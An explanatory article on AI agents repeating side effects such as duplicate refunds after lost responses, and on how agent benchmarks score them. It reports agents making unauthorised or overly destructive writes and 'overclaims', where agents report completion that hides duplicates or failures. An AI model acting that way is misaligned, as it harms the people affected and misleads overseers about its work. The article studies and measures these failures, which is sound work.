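# Repeated and unintended side effects of AI agents: how benchmarks score them, how they show in production, and how to measure their rate

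## What a repeated side effect is and how it comes about

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model only produces text. A program called the harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, runs the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results as text for the model to read. This loop continues until the model stops calling tools. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies agents that act twice, and many of its tests use a harness of about the simplest kind, with fixed instructions, the task as the first message, and a limit of 40 tool calls. Commercial harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex CLI add their own instructions, retry logic, and way of managing a long history.

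A tool call is a short structured message. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, it names a tool and lists arguments. For example, a sample request published with the July revision of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". This call is a read, because it only returns information. A write is a call that can change something outside the agent, such as by charging a card, sending an email or starting a deployment, and that change is called a side effect. Repeating a read wastes a little time, but repeating a write is worse because, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes, the agent does not own the systems it changes, and there is often no real way to undo the change.

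Suppose a customer paid $120 for three lamps and one arrived broken. A support agent has the task of refunding $40.

1. The model writes a call to the refund tool, with the number of the charge and the amount.
2. The harness sends the request over the network to the payment service.
3. The service returns $40 to the customer's card and records the refund.
4. The service's response gets lost on the way back. The harness waits, gives up, and passes the model a timeout error.
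5. The model treats the timeout as a failure and writes the same call again.
6. The service refunds another $40, and this time the confirmation arrives.
7. The agent reports that it has refunded $40. The customer has received $80.

The second refund can go through because $40 is only part of the charge. According to *Create a refund*, a page in the payment company Stripe's documentation, a merchant can refund a charge in parts until it is fully refunded, and any further refund raises an error. If the customer had bought only a $40 lamp, the service would have rejected the second call and the mistake would have cost nothing.

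The second $40 is a duplicate effect: a side effect that happens more often than the task requires. A duplicate effect is not the same thing as a repeated call, although the two often come together. If the network had lost the request on its way out, nothing would have happened in step 3, and the very same second call would have been correct. Duplicates can also arise when the agent calls the tool only once. The possible cases for the refund look like this:

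| Case | What the agent receives | What becomes of the first request | Customer's total if the agent resends after any timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | It never executes | $40 |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout or error | It executed before the error arrived | $80 |
| Late commit | Timeout | It is still in progress and executes later | $80 |
| Redelivery | Success | The network or a queue delivers it twice | $80, from a single call |

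After a lost acknowledgement, the agent could do a read-back, a query for recent refunds on this charge, which would show the first $40 if the service's reads are up to date. Under a late commit, this check fails if the agent makes it too early. In Li's standard version of this fault, the original request takes effect 90 seconds after the harness sent it, so an agent that reads back after ten seconds finds no refund, concludes that none will come, and issues a new one. Redelivery gives the agent no reason to check. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated an effect in 0.5% of episodes after a timeout that hid a completed write, and in 74% under redelivery.

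This also happens in software without AI. The *Status Codes* page for gRPC, a common system for calls between programs, warns that a "deadline exceeded" error can follow an operation that completed successfully. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises treating the outcome of a request that returns status 500, the generic server error, as undetermined. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that executes agents' actions, has a rule that a missing response, a timeout or a dead process is never evidence that the action didn't happen.

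### What happened and what the runtime observed

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, a paper of September, offer a notation that keeps the two apart. They call it an effect history. Some of its events take place in the world, and others record what the runtime (the software that carries out the agent's calls) has observed. Three kinds of event are enough for the refund:

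- attempt(a, ℓ): the runtime makes attempt a at the logical operation ℓ. The logical operation is the thing intended, here the refund for the broken lamp, however many attempts it takes.
- externalize(a, e): attempt a produces the effect e in the world.
- observe(a, s): the runtime records the outcome of attempt a as s, which is confirmed, failed or unknown.

The faulty refund then reads:

```
attempt(a1, refund_lamp)
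externalize(a1, e1)        # $40 reaches the customer
observe(a1, unknown)       # the response times out
attempt(a2, refund_lamp)
externalize(a2, e2)        # another $40
```

"Unknown" describes the runtime's record, not the refund itself, because the money has already moved by the third line. The same notation covers a late commit if externalize(a1, e1) is moved to the bottom of the list. In that case, the agent makes its second attempt before the first has had any effect.

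Trofimov and Novikov identify three things a runtime can do when an operation's outcome is unknown and might turn out to be unsafe. One is to re-issue the operation, as the support agent did, which duplicates the effect if both attempts take effect.

The agent can also assume that the request succeeded, tell the customer that the money is on its way, and close the ticket. If the network lost the request, the customer gets nothing, and the records show a finished job even though no refund was made. This category doesn't include an agent that forgets to issue a refund, because the paper's model excludes planning errors.

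The agent can also compensate blindly, reversing an action without checking that it happened. Suppose the customer writes back asking for a replacement lamp instead of the refund. The agent now has to reverse the $40 refund, so it charges the card $40 without finding out whether the refund ever went through. If it did not, the customer has now paid $160 for three lamps. Trofimov and Novikov count this as an error from the moment the agent issues the reversal, even if the refund turns out to have happened and the accounts balance, because the agent acted without knowing. They do not count a reversal made with a tool that looks up the original refund and acts only if it finds one.

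Waiting, running a query or asking a human adds no fourth error, because each only postpones the choice. An agent also cannot avoid the problem by following a fixed rule. If it never retries, it will never issue a refund twice, but it will leave some customers unpaid.

Databases have for decades resolved uncertain outcomes with a recovery procedure, in which the participants in a transaction determine what happened. A tool that belongs to another company doesn't take part in such a procedure, so the outcome of a request stays unknown until the tool provides a way to resolve it, such as a status query that gives an authoritative answer or a safe way to resend the request. Whether an agent can recover correctly therefore depends on both the agent and the tool contract, which is what the tool guarantees about its writes.

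### Where repetition can start

The support agent repeated its own call after reading an error. This is one of several ways a side effect can be repeated, and some of the others don't involve the model.

- The model's own retry. The model reads an error, takes it for a failure, and writes the call again. In one of Li's recorded runs GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, sends a release announcement by email, receives a server error although the message has gone out, and sends it a second time.
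- Regenerated code. Some agents write a block of program code that makes several calls, and when the block fails partway, the agent rewrites it and runs the earlier writes again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, a follow-up of November, describe a block that puts an item in a cart, creates an address, and fails while placing the order. They call this partial execution. It needs no network fault, since an ordinary bug in the generated code is enough.
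- Automatic retries in a client library. The library that sends the request for the agent resends it after a timeout, and the model sees only the final result. Li imitated common defaults with up to three resends at growing intervals. Every lost acknowledgement on an unprotected write then turned into a duplicate before the model had anything to react to.
- Redelivery. A network or queue that promises to deliver each message at least once sometimes delivers one twice.
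- Replay after a crash or a pause. A runtime that restarts a job goes back to the last step on record and repeats whatever the agent did after that point. AWS (Amazon Web Services) documents this as the default in its software kit for long-running jobs: any interruption runs the step again.
- Parallel agents. Two agents receive the same ticket, both look for an existing refund, both find none, and both issue one.

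Keeping good records only partly solves the problem of replay. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on a runtime for agents, reports a test with a six-stage job. The experimenters killed the agent's process after an outside service had permanently stored the effect of stage three, but before the agent could record that the stage was complete. Without a journal of finished stages, the restarted agent ran the earlier stages again. A journal protects the stages it lists, but the agent could not tell from the journal whether stage three had happened. All 24 runs ended with the correct output, but the outside service's database held 174 rows of effects instead of the expected 144, one for each of the six stages in each run.

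A pause within a single tool call can also lead to a repeated side effect. According to a glossary by Zuplo, which sells API management software, the July 2026 revision of MCP lets a tool answer a call by asking for more input, after which the client sends the original request again under a new message number. If the tool issued a refund before asking for input, it would have to recognise the second request by something other than its number to avoid issuing the refund again.

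### Idempotence and idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if running it several times leaves the same result as running it once. Setting the delivery address on an order to 12 Elm Street is idempotent, but adding $40 to the amount a customer has received is not. Shopify tells developers that requests which update or delete a record are idempotent as they stand, with some exceptions. Small differences in design can determine whether an operation is safe to repeat. The refund tool in Li's test environment is safe because it always returns the full charge and rejects a second attempt, while the partial refund of the lamp is unsafe.

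For writes that are not naturally idempotent, the usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with the request. The service executes requests carrying the same key at most once. Suppose the harness attaches the key "ticket-5512-lamp" to the $40 refund. The service pays the refund and stores its response under that key. If the response is lost and the agent resends the request with the same key, the service returns the stored response without paying again. If the original request is delayed and the second one executes first, the original has no effect when it arrives because its key has already been used. A redelivered copy has no effect for the same reason. Li proves that resending under one key until a confirmation arrives produces exactly one effect in all of these cases, provided that the service honours the key and returns the original outcome for repeats.

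Real services attach conditions. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* sets out the following for the older of its two interfaces:

- The service saves the response to the first request once execution has begun, and returns it for every repeat.
- A repeat with the same key but different details, say $45 where the first request had $40, produces an error.
- The service may delete a key after 24 hours, and a request that reuses it later counts as new.

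The client must also use the same key for every attempt. If it generates a new key for the retry, the service treats the retry as a request for a second refund. AWS's guide for agent builders, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, says this is where most teams go wrong.

A key prevents the duplicate, but it does not always tell the agent what happened. Stripe's older interface saves server errors along with successes. If the first refund request ended in a status 500, every retry under the same key gets the same 500 back. The customer is safe from a second payment, and the agent still has to look up the refund to learn whether there was a first one. Trofimov and Novikov make the general point in their September paper: removing duplicates rules out the first of their three errors and leaves the other two open. (Stripe's newer interface does better here. It tries to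 finish the failed work on a retry and returns an updated response.)

MCP has a field in which a tool can declare that repeating a call is safe. But Model Context Protocol (2026) describes such fields as hints that a client should not trust unless it trusts the server. The field also supplies no idempotency key, as Trofimov and Novikov observe.

### When the same call twice is correct

Now suppose that two of the three lamps arrived broken, so the agent should issue two $40 refunds on the same charge. It makes two identical calls, and the customer receives $80. The calls and the balance match those of the faulty run, but this time both refunds are correct.

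Engineers faced this problem before there were AI agents. Malcolm Featonby, a principal engineer at AWS, discusses it in an article on safe retries, which AWS announced in *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2021). In a passage preserved in a reader's notes on the annotation service Hypothesis, he gives the example of a customer who requests two identical virtual servers and may well want both. Amazon therefore prefers to let callers show their intent by attaching an identifier to each request, and it treats two requests as one only when their identifiers match.

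The alternative is to infer intent from the content of the call, but this can mistake a required write for a duplicate. In their November study, Trofimov and Novikov checked what would have happened in recorded agent runs if a service had treated every repeat of an earlier successful call, with the same arguments, as a duplicate. The rule would have caught most of the duplicated writes, but also at least 250 writes that the tasks required, across 30 episodes. In a typical case, the agent had emptied a shopping cart after the shop rejected an order and needed to add the same product again for the next order. The AWS guide for agents could lead to the same mistake. It recommends computing the key from the workflow's number, the type of task and the body of the request, so two intended $40 refunds in one workflow would share a key unless something in the request distinguished them.

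So one can define a duplicate only relative to the task. Li's definition does this by counting. For each effect j that the task calls for, let r_j be the number of times it should happen and x_j the number of times it did happen during the run. The number of duplicates is then

D = Σ_j max(0, x_j − r_j).

When x = 2, there is one duplicate if one lamp was broken (r = 1) and none if two were (r = 2). The definition needs a task that fixes r_j, and Li's tasks do this carefully, for example by requiring exactly one post on each named platform. A real support ticket may leave the number to be inferred, and then two reasonable people could disagree about whether a second refund was a duplicate.

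Li also counts effects that the agent later reversed. If the support agent notices its mistake and charges the customer $40 to correct it, x is still 2, because the second refund happened and the customer may already have seen it on a statement. The final balance, though, is the same as after a faultless run.

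## How benchmark scoring treats repeated actions

Agent benchmarks score runs differently, and the double refund can earn anything from full marks to a fail. A benchmark that compared only the final balance would pass a support agent that refunded the lamp twice and then charged $40 back. It might also pass an agent that left the customer with $80, depending on which records it compares.

Three runs are enough to test a scoring rule. In each, the task is to issue one $40 refund on the $120 charge.

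- Double refund: the agent issues two refunds and stops, so the customer has $80.
- Reversed refund: the agent issues two refunds, realises its mistake, and charges the card $40.
- Correct retry: the network loses the first request, the agent calls the refund tool again, and the customer gets $40 once.

A rule for duplicate effects should fail the double refund and pass the correct retry. People can reasonably disagree about the reversed refund, because the customer ends up with the right amount but only after an unexplained charge to the card.

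### Comparing the final state

Final-state scoring grades the environment at the end of a run, regardless of the steps the agent took. The strict version stores the state that a faultless run would leave and passes a run only if its final state is identical. A looser version passes a run if its final state meets every condition on a list. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's policy. The benchmark compares final database states, according to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a different scoring rule.

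ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 tasks in five fictional businesses, uses both versions. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes how the benchmark collects its evidence. Each run gets freshly started tool servers loaded with the same records, which the agent can change only through its tools. When the conversation ends, the harness calls a function on each server, unavailable to the agent, that returns what Microsoft calls the effects. In the published examples, these are the final state of the records. A change the agent made and then undid would be missing unless it left a record of its own.

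One task is to add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking whose list of special requests is empty. The article gives two ways to test the result:

- Compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and two databases with the same hash have, for practical purposes, the same content. The run passes if the hash of the final database equals the hash of the expected one.
- Check individual fields. The run passes if the text is in the list of special requests, the support ticket has the status "solved", and the ticket carries the right resolution code.

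If the agent adds the request twice and the tool appends both copies to the list, the run fails the hash test because the hashes differ, but it passes the field test because the text is in the list.

Refunds work the same way. If the database holds one row per refund, a strict comparison catches the double refund, and so does a check that refunds on the charge total $40. A check only that a $40 refund exists misses it. But if the database stores only a status, the second refund leaves it at "refunded", and no test of the final state can detect the repeat. Similarly, the reversed refund leaves three rows in a database that records every payment, but no trace in one that keeps only a balance.

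AppWorld, a simulated world of phone-style apps in which agents act by writing Python code, also checks the rest of the database. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes AppWorld's scoring as unit tests on the state together with checks for unexpected modifications. A rule of this kind computes the difference Δ between the database before and after the run, meaning all rows added, deleted or changed. The run passes if Δ contains every required change and nothing outside a list of allowed changes. This scores side effects in general better, because an agent that issues the right refund but also deletes the customer's address now fails.

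Whether the double refund fails the test depends on how the test's author wrote the list of allowed changes. If the list permits one new row with a given amount, the second row is unexpected and the run fails. If it permits new rows in the refunds table, the run passes. The scorer also detects changes only in the tables it compares. Trofimov and Novikov, who took their own database snapshots of AppWorld runs for their November study, found that their tool had at first skipped large tables and so missed every change to a shopping cart.

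The score also depends on when the scorer reads the database. Under a late commit, the original request may execute after the agent has finished. A scorer that reads the database immediately would then record one refund and miss a second that arrives a minute later. LIMBO, the benchmark in Li's study, lets requests still in progress complete before it grades the run.

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for final-state scoring, because many tasks have more than one correct route. Microsoft's article gives an example of a brittle test that requires exactly four calls in order: get the booking, get the customer's profile, change the booking, and update the ticket. An agent would fail if it opened the ticket first, skipped the profile because it didn't need it, or repeated a read after a temporary error, even though none of these would make any difference to the hotel guest.

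Comparing states also requires only one expected state per task and an equality check, which gives the same result every time without a human or model judge. It exposes agents that claim to have done something they haven't. In the quiet-room task, an agent might confirm the request to the guest while the booking's list stays empty, and a grader that read only the conversation could well pass it. Comparing states can also detect duplicates that result from a single call. If a queue delivers a refund request twice, the database holds two refunds, although the agent's record of calls contains one.

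A strict comparison of records can catch duplicates, but it also fails correct runs that leave slightly different records, such as a support note with different wording. Benchmark designers therefore compare only the fields that matter, so they can miss duplicates that appear only in the other fields. Adding conditions on counts and totals can catch these duplicates, but only the ones the designers anticipated.

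ThinkingBox-Bench also shows why readers can learn little about duplicate actions from a benchmark's failure statistics. Microsoft ran 12 models on every task 20 times, and the best model, GPT-5.4, passed 65.36% of its runs. On average, 12.1% of failed runs were in the category "wrong state change", which covers successful writes with a wrong record, policy, value or side effect. This category would include runs that failed because of a duplicate, but it also includes other errors, such as refunds to the wrong customer. Microsoft doesn't count duplicates separately, and the failure statistics would exclude any run that passed despite a duplicate.

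### Comparing the agent's calls

Some benchmarks compare the agent's calls with a reference list. Under exact matching, a run passes if its sequence of calls equals the reference sequence. The double refund and the correct retry both fail because each has two refund calls and the list has one, although in the correct retry the customer received exactly what the task required. Redelivery passes because the agent called once. Exact matching gets both the correct retry and redelivery wrong because it counts requests rather than effects.

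A more lenient version requires only that each expected call appear somewhere in the run. It passes the correct retry, but it also passes the double refund, because a run with two refund calls contains the expected one.

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, combines comparisons of states and of calls. OpenJarvis' *taubench*, the documentation of a program that reads τ²-bench's scores, lists four parts of its evaluator: checks of the database state, matching of actions, checks of what the agent communicated, and assertions in natural language. One might expect a duplicate to fail at least one of these. Yet the scorer accepts a duplicated refund, according to Trofimov and Novikov, who attribute this finding to *When to Cross the Rubicon*, a 2026 preprint by Mohammadi and colleagues. The preprint examines duplicated effects after a crash, and in 30 live runs it also found that agents' reports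 of completion hid duplicates.

Trofimov and Novikov do not say how the second refund passed the scorer, but the kinds of check narrow the possible explanations. A check of the database state could miss it if the records store a status rather than each payment, if the duplicate took place in a system outside the compared database, or if the check doesn't count refunds. Action matching could miss it only if the rule tolerates extra calls or the duplicate arose without a further call from the agent. A task may also use only some of the four parts. The explanation matters for repairing the scorer, because a stricter comparison would help only if the second refund is in the database.

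A different approach asks whether each call was valid, with no reference list at all. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, define a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its specification, its preconditions hold in the current state, and any earlier results it refers to exist. They then find the first point at which a run goes wrong. For a run of T calls, the first-error depth is

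FED = the smallest k for which the first k calls are not all executable,

or T + 1 if every call is executable. This can reveal trouble that a final-state score conceals. In one of their tests, GPT-5.4 followed a plan that nothing had checked, on 200 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL v3. It reached the required outcome in 94% of runs, but only 47% of runs were free of invalid calls. When a verifier checked the plan before execution, that share rose to 94%.

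However, Rezaeian and colleagues set out to measure whether an agent can keep issuing valid calls, and a duplicate is very often valid. Their measure can therefore score a harmful duplicate better than a harmless one. A second $40 refund on a $120 charge satisfies every precondition, so the call is executable and the run counts as flawless. If the charge were only $40 and the payment service rejected the second refund, the run would contain an invalid call and score worse, although the mistake did no harm.

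### Counting excess calls

Han, Fang and colleagues at the ride-hailing company Didi wanted to measure effort as well as success. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, present 58 ride-booking tasks in Chinese. For each task, human annotators played the part of the agent, and the median number of tool calls and messages they needed became the reference. Let e_tool be the number of tool calls an agent makes beyond the reference, and e_turn the number of extra messages to the user, with both set to zero if the agent stays within it. The score is

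U = success × 0.88^e_tool × 0.78^e_turn,

where success is 1 or 0 according to a panel of three language models. (The factors are rounded. The paper estimates them from 320 judgements in which people compared two successful runs of the same task.)

To apply this to the refund, suppose the reference consists of two calls, one to look up the charge and one to refund it, and the panel counts every run below as a success.

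| What the agent does after the timeout | Tool calls | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds again at once, and duplicates the refund | 3 | 0.88 |
| Checks, finds the first refund, and stops | 3 | 0.88 |
| Checks, finds no refund, and refunds again | 4 | 0.78 |

The agent that duplicated the refund scores the same as the one that checked and stopped, and the agent that correctly handled a lost request scores lower than both. If the reference had consisted of four calls, all of these agents would have scored 1.

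The environment distinguishes 18 tools that read from 8 that write, but the formula counts a search and a booking the same. Han and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tested the score on 75 further pairs of runs for which people had expressed a preference. It predicted the preference in 90.6% of the pairs that differed in messages, but in only half of the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, which is no better than chance. People preferred the run with more calls as often as the one with fewer. A second annotator agreed with the first in 78.3% of such cases, so these preferences were not just noise. People apparently responded to the purpose of the extra calls, which a count does not capture.

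Some runs with repeated writes also pass the success panel. In one successful run, the agent cancelled and rebooked the first leg of a trip with several stops. If the task needed one booking of that leg, this is a reversed duplicate, and a real driver might already have set out by the time of the cancellation. Han and colleagues list the run as an example of inefficiency, with four excess tool calls and six excess messages. The formula deducts about 0.14, mostly for the messages, and the score would have been the same if four needless searches had replaced the excess calls.

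### Comparing writes with what the user authorised

*Task Success Is Not Enough* argues that an agent can finish a task and still do something nobody asked for. Of these benchmarks, its SABench comes closest to a general rule for unintended side effects, but it can still miss a duplicate action.

Each task comes with a set of authorised writes, A_explicit. The scoring program goes through the agent's trace and extracts the sequence W of successful writes. It reduces each write to five items: the tool, the action, the target (a message, event or ticket), the fields that changed, and whether the write reached anyone outside the workspace. The benchmark's term for an unauthorised write is collateral damage, and the formula is

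CD = set(W) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit).

The backslash means "without". A_implicit is a small allowance for bookkeeping. In practice, it lets an agent mark an email as read when it also replies to, forwards or files it. If anything is left over, the run has collateral damage.

SABench has no payment tool, but its formula would miss a duplicate refund. If a run makes the same authorised write w twice, the sequence W is (w, w). A set contains each element only once, so set(W) = {w}, and removing the authorised write leaves CD empty. Converting the sequence to a set drops the second refund before the comparison with the authorised writes begins.

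The same thing happens in one of SABench's own tasks, where the user asks the agent to respond to a client's emailed complaint about a fault. The only authorised write is a reply to the email's original sender, and the goal condition is that a reply is written on the email. Four of the eleven models the paper tested also commented on a linked internal ticket, which the formula correctly flags. But if an agent sends the client the same reply twice, both replies reduce to the same five items, the set merges them, and the goal condition holds. The benchmark therefore records a successful run with no collateral damage.

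The goal conditions could in principle catch the repeated write. To check them, the scoring program replays the full sequence W in order, not the set, so the replayed mailbox contains both replies and a condition such as "exactly one reply" would fail the run. But the paper uses the goal conditions only to establish that the agent achieved the requested outcome, and leaves any write they don't mention to the authorisation check. That check can catch an extra write of a different kind, but it passes a second copy of a permitted one, which therefore goes undetected unless a goal condition limits the number. The appendix recalculates the results under three other authorisation policies, all of them more permissive, and none counts how often a write occurred.

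The two writes are merged only if they have the same target. A tool that creates tickets might give each one a new number, and the second ticket could then count as a different, unauthorised write. The paper does not specify how the five items identify a newly created object. The scoring program also ignores failed calls, and after a lost acknowledgement the trace shows the first refund as a timeout. If the program treated this timeout as a failed call, it would leave the refund out of W, so even a version that counted writes would find only one. This problem does not arise in SABench, which, as Trofimov and Novikov note, does not consider recovery from errors.

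Oddly, the formula also records a violation for the agent that reverses the refund but not for the one that leaves the customer with $80. The corrective $40 charge is a write that the user never authorised, so it counts as collateral damage.

Counting would repair the rule for most ordinary duplicates. Let n(w) be the number of times the write w occurs in W, and a(w) the number of times the user authorised it, which is zero for anything outside the authorised set. The number of excess writes is then

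Σ_w max(0, n(w) − a(w)).

This gives 1 for the double refund and still flags the comment on the internal ticket. Each task's author must specify how many times a write may happen, which is easy enough for most office tasks.

SABench measures other unintended writes through 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks built around four kinds of trap: an ambiguous request, a similar-looking target, a change that spreads to linked records or other people, and a tempting extra action. Eleven models each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised write in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised write.

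The 12.8% includes runs on 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question before writing anything. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as meeting the goal, even when the agent guessed. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that make up the 12.8%. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 runs that met the goal (4.1%) included an unauthorised write. This is the better measure of how often an agent does what it was told but also makes unauthorised changes.

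Final success also poorly predicted which model made fewer unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal at almost the same rate (87.6% and 88.1%), but made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs, respectively. In a test of a possible remedy, three of the models received instructions to stop and ask before certain writes. Runs with unauthorised writes fell by 52% to 71%, but goal completion also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, so a benchmark that scored only goals would have measured the change as a decline in performance.

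How many writes count as unauthorised depends on the definition used. If only writes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate drops from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people independently judged 106 writes from the benchmark without knowing its verdicts. A majority gave a definite answer for 78 of the writes, matching the benchmark's verdict on 72, and there was no such majority for the other 28.

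### Wrong targets and excess scope

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a test deployment. Each task is worded in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague, while the environment and the correct action stay the same.

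For every task, a hand-written scoring program lists the objects that the agent should change and the objects that must remain as they are. It compares the environment before and after the run, with the help of command logs and records of what the simulated services did, and produces three yes-or-no signals:

- Intended (I): the agent performed the correct action on the correct object.
- Wrong target (W): the agent acted on another object, for example a different branch.
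- Excess scope (O): the action went beyond what the task required. This includes a broader or more destructive command than necessary, even if the agent used it on the correct object.

A run is a safe success if I holds and neither W nor O does. It is useful to separate the two violations because they need different remedies. A clearer branch name would help an agent that picks the wrong branch, but not one that picks the right branch and then uses a needlessly destructive command.

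A repeated action doesn't fit either violation well. For example, one task is to add a comment to an issue. If the agent posts the comment twice, both copies are on the right issue, and each call is as narrow as it should be. One could argue that two comments exceed the minimal scope, and some of the scoring programs may treat a repeat that way, since they are specific to each task. In a task to increase the traffic to a new version, an agent that made the increase twice could well fail because the final value would be wrong. But the paper doesn't measure repetition, so a duplicate would either go unrecorded or be counted only as excess scope.

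The error rate also depends on which runs are counted. Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted had a wrong target, excess scope or both. The abstract gives this range as a share of runs, without saying that it covers only those in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or did nothing, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Vague targets caused most of the errors. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share of safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique object to 8.6% when it was vaguest about the object. Ji and colleagues deliberately made many of their instructions unclear, so neither range is an estimate for ordinary work.

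### Counting effects on a ledger

LIMBO grades its runs using an effect ledger, which records every side effect at the service when it takes place. The ledger has no entry for a request that the network lost, and two entries for a request that a queue delivered twice. Corrections add entries and never delete any.

Li defines success using three counts for each effect: how many times it is required (r_j), how many times it actually occurs (x_j), and how many of those occurrences are still in place at the end (ℓ_j).

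- Task success: ℓ_j ≥ r_j for every required effect, and the agent damaged no unrelated record.
- Exactly-once success: the run is a task success, and x_j ≤ r_j for every required effect.

For the lamp, r = 1, and the possible runs come out like this:

| Run | x | ℓ | Task success | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct retry | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Double refund | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
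| Reversed refund | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| No refund | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Task success is like a lenient final-state score, which measures whether the customer got the refund. Exactly-once success also limits what the agent can do along the way. An agent that charges a customer twice and then refunds one of the charges is scored the same way as the reversed refund because, in Li's words, "a refunded double charge was still charged."

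This is arguably too harsh, since an agent that corrects its own mistake is better than one that leaves it. Li addresses this by reporting several numbers. Besides the two kinds of success, the grader counts duplicates that remain at the end, damage to unrelated records, unrequested writes, and "overclaims", in which the agent reports completion although the task failed or a duplicate remains. Because the grader lists remaining duplicates separately, a reader who cares only about the final outcome can find the runs in which the agent cleaned up.

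Scoring with a ledger keeps the main advantage of final-state scoring, which is that the agent can look things up in any order, check any number of times, and resend a request that never arrived without losing points. However, the benchmark must control the services. In a sandbox, the same program that executes a refund can write the ledger entry, but a company whose agents use other companies' tools has no such record. The grader also needs a way to decide whether a given refund or post is an instance of the effect the task concerns.

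Most benchmarks that test how agents cope with broken tools do not keep a ledger of which writes took effect. Li reviews several, including ones that inject timeouts and partial responses, and finds that they measure whether the agent completes the task. None records whether a write that appeared to fail took effect, so an agent loses no points for duplicating it. IdempotencyBench, from this year, does keep a hidden ledger, but according to Li its published results are for scripted agents, which follow a fixed program.

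Applied to the three refund runs, the rules give the following results.

| Scoring rule | Where used | Double refund | Reversed refund | Correct retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the whole final state | τ-bench, some ThinkingBox-Bench tests | Caught only if it changes the compared state | Caught only if it leaves a trace in that state | Passes |
| Conditions on chosen fields | Other ThinkingBox-Bench tests | Caught only if a condition covers the number or total | Usually missed | Passes |
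| Database difference with a check for unexpected changes | AppWorld | Caught only if the second row counts as unexpected | Caught only if it leaves a trace in the difference | Passes |
| State checks combined with action matching | τ²-bench | Missed in the test that Trofimov and Novikov report | Depends on the checks in use | Depends on the checks in use |
| Exact list of calls | Reference-matching scores | Caught if the agent made both calls | Caught | Wrongly fails |
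| Presence of expected calls | Lenient reference matching | Missed | Missed | Passes |
| Set of authorised writes | SABench | Missed if the two writes are identical | Flags the correction and misses the duplicate | Passes |
| Wrong target and excess scope | UnderspecBench | Missed unless the task's own program treats it as excess scope | Depends on the task's program | Passes |
| Count of excess calls | RideWay | Small deduction above the reference number | Larger deduction | Same deduction as the double refund |
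| Effect ledger with required counts | LIMBO | Caught | Caught | Passes |

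## How often agents repeat an action when a response is lost or misleading

An effect ledger lets an experimenter count duplicates. To learn how agents act when they can't tell whether a write took effect, the experimenter also has to control what the agents see. For the $40 refund, the timeout should look the same to the agent whether the network lost the request or only the response. The agent should resend only if the request never arrived, so it has to find out what happened or take an action that is safe in both cases.

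An agent can pass a timeout test without checking what happened if the timed-out action never takes effect, or always does. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, under simulated timeouts and other faults. On a timeout, the simulator returned the error without running the tool, so resending was always right, and an agent that resent everything without checking would have looked robust. In a test where the write always took effect, an agent that never resent anything would pass.

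According to Li, Shengyao Sun's preprint *Did It Happen?* (2026) tested five models on 81 software-engineering task templates, each with two versions that return the same timeout. In one version the write has completed without the model seeing it, and in the other it has not. The models resent blindly about half the time, unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. Sun left out services whose reads lag behind their writes, and writes that take effect only in part. Li adopted the pairing for LIMBO and added both cases, along with late commits and redelivery.

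### LIMBO's services and faults

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. They differ in the ways real services do. Billing accepts idempotency keys, but email doesn't. Queries for recent deployments always return up-to-date results, while a sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and a post on the Chinese platform Weibo can take three minutes to appear in its listing. X has no listing, so the agent cannot check a post there.

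The tasks come from twelve templates, such as announcing a release on two platforms, billing several customers for an invoice, or moving a new version of a service to a test system and then to production. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once. The agent can use the services' own tools, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a human operator, who looks up what really happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. The agent ends the run with a report that gives a status and lists any operations it is unsure about.

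Li attaches one fault to one write in each episode, and the same fault strikes the same write for every model. Eight of the twelve fault modes leave the agent uncertain or misinformed:

| What the agent receives | What happens to the write | Recovery that leaves one effect |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | It never executes | Check, then resend |
| Timeout | It executed, and the response got lost | Check, then leave it |
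| Timeout | It executes 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Resend under the same key, or wait and ask the operator |
| Timeout | It executes after a random delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Resend under the same key |
| Server error | It never executes | Check, then resend |
| Server error | It executed anyway | Check, then leave it |
| Timeout on a batch of rows | The first half of the rows went in | Check, then send only the missing rows |
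| Success | It executed twice | Send a key with the first request |

In the other four modes, the action has not taken effect and the error is straightforward: a temporary outage, a permanent outage, a rate limit, or a field that the service has renamed.

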